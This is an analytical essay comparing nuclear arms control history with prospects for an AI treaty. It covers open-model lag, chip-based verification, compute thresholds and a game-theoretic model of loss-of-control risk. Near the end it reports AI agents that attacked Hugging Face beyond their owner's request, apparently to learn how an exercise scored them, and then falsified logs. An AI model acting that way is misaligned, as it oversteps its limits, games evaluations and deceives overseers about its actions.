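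| **The great powers know more about each other** | Each can test the models the other releases | Inspection slightly easier |

### A lead of months instead of years

The American atomic monopoly lasted four years, far longer than the current lead in AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models on that index by four months on average. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since October 2025.

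The gap between the United States and China is about the same size, because the strongest open models are mostly Chinese. In Epoch's spring figures, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April, scored 151.6 points, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days later, scored 159.4. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed Kimi's score in November 2025, five months earlier. The margins of error on the two April scores overlap, so a difference of a single month means little. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a longer lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, where the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

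Other measurements differ. The newsletter Interconnects puts the gap between open and closed models on Epoch's index at three to seven months since DeepSeek's R1 model. It notes that CAISI, a US government testing centre, uses different benchmarks, including a private one, and that this choice can exaggerate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues instead that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. But it also warns that people running private tests often access Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models look worse than they are. None of these figures covers models that companies have not released.

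Even a lead of eight months is short enough to make the old dispute over who gives up what first easier to settle. Truman would have had to surrender a monopoly that he thought might last for years, whereas an American president today would be surrendering something that China may have by next summer anyway. The talks between Baruch's speech and the December vote took six and a half months, which is about how long a Chinese company now needs to reach the level an American company had when the talks began.

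A short lead also has drawbacks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, a mathematical model by Stafford and two colleagues, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and spending on safety can even raise the risk by encouraging a developer to release an immature system sooner. In another, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, and concludes that a leading AI project would probably leak ideas at a similar rate and so could not count on having time at the end to work on safety.

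Open models also limit what any treaty can achieve. The plans of 1946 could aim to dispose of every bomb because the United States held them all. No government can recall the open model Kimi K2.6, because nobody knows who has copies. A treaty could therefore restrict only models better than those already in circulation, and that threshold rises as developers release better open models during negotiations.

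### Chips in place of uranium

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* is the most careful early argument that inspectors could police an AI treaty. Baker, who did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, looked at how governments had verified compliance with promises not to acquire nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet nuclear weapons, and bans on nuclear testing.

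The strongest verification system of each kind has had no known major failure, but the weaker systems before them did fail. The International Atomic Energy Agency's older inspections did not reveal secret nuclear facilities that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built. Baker also notes that neither superpower is widely thought to have tried the worst possible violation of their treaties, building far more weapons than allowed, so nobody knows whether the inspectors would have caught it.

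Baker then took each objection that governments had raised in nuclear negotiations and asked how serious it would be for AI. The study covers only rules on training large models with thousands of specialised chips. It also covers only one way of checking compliance, which is through mechanisms built into the chips, such as a log of a chip's activity that shows whether anyone has tampered with it.

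Three difficulties stood out:

- **Secrecy.** Governments would have to say where their data centres are. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which was surely harder. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their design.
- **Cost.** Baker's rough calculation was that inspecting large data centres would cost less than inspecting the world's nuclear plants, or about the same.
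- **Lack of precedent.** Inspectors began with research reactors in the 1960s and gained access to other plants gradually. In their early years, governments would have regarded the short-notice visits that are now routine as an intolerable breach of sovereignty.

The conclusion was that each difficulty could be reduced to a level governments had managed before if engineers developed affordable ways to check chips without revealing their owners' secrets, and if governments set up a modest inspection system early, with room to grow.

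Neither condition has been met. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which argues for an AI "pause button", describes chips that refuse to exceed a set amount of computing, chips that need a licence to keep running, and a global register of chip owners. It acknowledges that not all of this is ready to use, especially the hardware changes. MIRI's more recent estimate of two to five years for secure monitoring devices suggests that the engineering has moved slowly since Baker wrote. A later article in AI Frontiers proposes doing without such devices and giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Governments could start that sooner, but auditors would see much more than they would with the devices.

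Baker's comparison holds best for chips and least well for what people make with them.

| | Can inspectors find it? | Does it leave traces? | Can someone copy it? | Who can supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Uranium and enrichment plants** | Usually, with help from spies | Yes, particles that last for years | No | Many countries |
| **Chips and data centres** | Large sites, yes; a few chips, no | Only if somebody keeps records | No | A handful of companies |
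| **Weights** | No | No | Yes, at almost no cost | Anyone who trains or steals a model |
| **Algorithms** | No | No | Yes, by reading or remembering them | Any good researcher |

Inspectors can supervise the supply of chips more easily than the supply of uranium, because so few companies make the best chips. But uranium leaves traces where people have handled it. When the International Atomic Energy Agency took samples at three suspected sites in Iran, it found man-made uranium particles at all three, and Iran struggled to explain them. If somebody trained an illegal model in a warehouse and then emptied the building, inspectors who arrived a year later would find nothing comparable.

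AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) goes further, arguing that AI has no input that governments can withhold as they withhold plutonium. It cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and predicts that Chinese companies will eventually learn to make their own. The smuggling shows that chips can cross a border unnoticed. It is weaker evidence that a treaty would fail, because Beijing has no reason to enforce an American export ban but would have promised to enforce a treaty it had signed. Chinese chip production would be a more serious problem for a plan meant to last decades. If an agreement depends on three or four companies controlling the supply, it should include new suppliers before they start production.

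### The same ability from less computing

Uranium is easier to limit by treaty than computing, partly because the amount needed for a bomb changes slowly, while the computing needed for a given level of AI falls quickly. By Epoch's figures, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scored 126 points on the index. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴, a fifth as many, and scored 146.

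Al Ramiah and colleagues say regulators often propose a first limit of 10²⁵ operations. By Epoch's estimates, that limit would have covered GPT-4 but not the much more capable DeepSeek-V3.2. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ would have covered both, but it too would need to be lowered.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts regularly revise the limit, lowering it whenever a model reaches a known level of ability with less computing than before. The weakness is that the panel can act only after somebody has built such a model. If the owner has already released the weights, the new limit comes too late for that model.

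The revisions would also reopen the dispute over the veto. The European Commission can update the thresholds in the EU's AI law without a full vote of the European Parliament, but the United States and China have no such body above them, so either could refuse a lower threshold that hurt its own companies. Baker found that nuclear inspectors got new powers fairly quickly when a majority vote was enough. Changes that each country's legislature had to approve took years longer, and some countries still haven't adopted them. In 1946 the parties disagreed about who would vote on punishment, whereas an AI treaty would need someone to decide what the rule was, perhaps every year.

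### Private companies and millions of customers

In 1946 the American government owned the country's atomic industry, so it could offer the industry to an international authority without needing shareholders' approval or losing many civilian customers. The Acheson-Lilienthal scheme for international ownership relied on this. The dangerous part of the industry was also limited to a few plants at the time.

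An authority that wanted to own AI would have to buy or seize some of the most valuable companies in the world. That is probably the main reason so few current plans propose ownership and most rely on inspectors instead.

Private ownership is less of an obstacle to inspection than it looks. Nuclear inspectors visit many privately owned plants, and companies have worried about industrial espionage from the beginning. Japan pressed for especially strict rules on what inspectors could disclose. Yet the International Atomic Energy Agency reported in 1998 that, in almost thirty years of handling confidential information, it had no substantiated case of a leak and no complaint of one from any government. The agency was judging its own record, which makes the report less reliable, but its member states would have had good reason to contradict it if it were false.

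Governments were most reluctant to accept inspections in the parts of the nuclear industry where they were strongest. The big uranium producers, for example, opposed inspections of mines. If AI follows the same pattern, the United States will object to inspections of chip designs, and China may object to inspections of robot or battery factories.

The bigger difference is that AI has many more users. AI Frontiers points out that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI has uses in almost every industry. Shutting down a rival's reactors in 1946 would have disrupted only some scientists' work, but shutting down data centres now would stop hospitals, banks and software companies from working normally, in neutral countries as well as the guilty one. The accused government would know that neutral countries would press for delay.

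On the other hand, commerce makes it easier for the United States and China to assess each other's AI. Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to examine, and American companies sell access to theirs, so an analyst in either country can test the other's released models within days. Americans had no such access to Soviet nuclear technology under Stalin, because the Soviet Union did not sell them reactors.

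### A danger to whoever builds it

A government that built an atomic bomb endangered other people, whereas the makers of a superintelligence would suffer along with their enemies if they lost control of it. Physicists did consider a danger to everybody in 1942, when Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, but Hans Bethe and others calculated that it would not, and the project went on. Nobody can do a similar calculation for a superintelligence. Zaidi and Dafoe also consider accidents harder to manage in AI because, unlike a bomb or a power station, it is a complex system that adapts.

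This ought to help. To see how much, suppose that a government gains 50 if it builds a superintelligence first, loses 50 if its rival does, and loses 100 if either of them loses control. The numbers are invented. If both race, each is equally likely to win, and the haste makes the chance of losing control 30 per cent. Each can then expect

0.7 × 0 − 0.3 × 100 = −30

If both stop, each gets 0, so both would gain from a treaty. But say that a government stops alone, and its rival, no longer in a hurry, runs only a 20 per cent risk. The government that stopped can expect

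0.8 × (−50) − 0.2 × 100 = −60

which is worse than racing. And the rival can expect 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100, or 20, which is better than the treaty. So both governments know the race is dangerous, and both still want to run it. All three disputes of 1946 survive.

Now let q be the chance that a government building alone loses control. Going ahead alone pays only if

50(1 − q) − 100q > 0

or q below one third. Above that, neither side wants a superintelligence once the other has stopped. Cheating no longer tempts anybody, and inspectors need only reassure. One government could even stop first, because its rival would then have no reason to continue. The dispute over sequence, which nobody could settle in the 1940s, would more or less disappear.

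It would disappear only if both governments believed the risk was that high, and each knew that the other did. If Beijing put the risk at 40 per cent and Washington at 5, Washington would carry on. There is little public evidence that either government believes this. According to the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group, Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Three months later his government withdrew a rule restricting the spread of advanced chips, saying it would have stifled innovation. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, announced a plan for governing AI worldwide, but a government may want such a plan for other reasons, without thinking that AI could escape its makers' control.

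It would also be hard to extract a value of q from what Trump said about AI around the Shenzhen meeting.

### Hiroshima and Hugging Face

Hatz finds the same contrast in several of the works she reviewed. Hiroshima led to agreement that atomic bombs were dangerous, but there is no such agreement about AI. The Hiroshima bomb killed perhaps 140,000 people by the end of 1945, and less than six months after it fell, the United Nations had set up a commission to control atomic energy.

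The closest equivalent so far is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. It had no known casualties, and most people had never heard of Hugging Face. About eleven weeks later, the United States and China agreed on their incident channel, although neither government has said the attack was the reason.

The attack was a much weaker warning than Hiroshima, but its lesson was more useful. Hiroshima frightened people, but it also showed every general staff in the world, including Stalin's, that the bomb worked and that they lacked it. The agents at Hugging Face, by contrast, were doing something their owner had not asked for. METR's investigation found that they seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the exercise scored them. A government that studies the episode has reason to worry about its own systems as well as its rival's, and the calculation above depends on governments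 having that worry.

A military planner could also see several hundred agents that coordinate an attack and then falsify the logs as a capable cyber force.

Warnings are most useful when an institution already exists to be strengthened. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency could begin using powers it had never exercised, such as taking environmental samples, while its members negotiated new ones. Rafael Grossi, who later became the agency's head, said Iraq was to nuclear inspections what Chernobyl was to nuclear safety. In July 2026, AI had no international inspectorate to strengthen. This is a good argument for Baker's second condition, a modest system set up early, even if its first inspectors have very little to do.

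### When is enough enough?

The value of nuclear weapons rises suddenly and then levels off. According to AI Frontiers, even one old and crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. But once a country has enough weapons to strike back after a surprise attack, more of them add little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a plateau. Agreement was so difficult in 1946 because the Soviet Union was being asked to stay at zero and forgo the large gain from a first bomb. The plateau helped the negotiators of 1972, who only had to persuade two governments with thousands of warheads to stop adding launchers.

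AI seems to lack both the jump in power that a country gets from its first few nuclear weapons and the plateau after which more weapons add little. A somewhat better model is only somewhat more useful. Small violations would therefore be less frightening than a few hidden bombs in a disarmed world, and inspectors would not have to catch every one. But no government can feel that it has enough AI, and an advantage in AI research can grow by itself, unlike a hidden stock of warheads. A hidden project that started level with its rivals and improved 3 per cent faster each month would be almost three times as good as theirs after three years.

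A superintelligence could still produce such a jump by giving its owner a lasting advantage. AI Frontiers accepts this possibility but calls it ambiguous and unproven. Whether AI resembles the first bomb or the ten-thousandth therefore depends on the same question that divides the governments, and a treaty designed for one case would work poorly in the other.

The plateau also matters in another study Hatz reviewed, a 2025 paper by Boudreaux and three colleagues for RAND, an American research institute. By her account, *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* contrasts the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to lock in American dominance. The treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both preferred that no other country join them. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt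 that a broad agreement on AI is likely until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would look like and see what they would gain from restraint.

The history is persuasive, but the advice to wait for a balance is uncomfortable. The superpowers took more than twenty years to reach one, and nearly went to war over Cuba along the way. If AI progress never levels off, the two sides could wait for a balance that never arrives. A more optimistic paper by Sarah Kreps in the Perry World House collection argues that faster development of AGI could make relations between the powers more stable. That would require the race to end at a point where they could safely stop.

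### Critics who would drop the comparison

AI Frontiers argues for abandoning the nuclear model altogether. It describes the International Atomic Energy Agency as the centre of an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody else can get. It recommends learning instead from the US Food and Drug Administration, the bodies that set rules for aviation and telecommunications, and the Law of the Sea. These are sensible models for most of what AI does. But airlines follow common rules because planes that don't will crash or be refused a landing, and no aviation treaty has had to persuade a great power to give up a technology it thought might decide a war.

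Hatz defends the comparison on different grounds. She argues that most of the 43 works do not depend on AI being like uranium. The comparison instead provides ideas such as deterrence for describing the differences precisely, lessons about what to avoid, or encouragement from the fact that serious people once proposed something as radical as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Specialists from both fields were still discussing the lessons in February 2026, at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

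Her defence is a little too easy. If a comparison counts as useful whether or not it fits, it can never fail, so it cannot guide anyone by itself. Guidance has to come from particular lessons, which can turn out to be wrong. The advice to count chips as inspectors count uranium depends on chips remaining scarce, and would become bad advice if they did not. The lesson that a side will refuse if it has to disclose everything first does not depend on any property of uranium.

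Another RAND report, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), offers a more practical test. AI might suit nuclear-style control if it poses serious and widespread dangers, takes great resources to acquire, and depends on physical equipment that governments can monitor. AI that is dangerous but easy to acquire might need rules more like those for genetic engineering.

AI is difficult to control because abilities that only a few companies have at first later become available to almost anyone. In April 2026, only a few companies with enormous data centres could build the best models. Based on Epoch's measurements, anyone with a good internet connection could expect to download a comparable model by that autumn.
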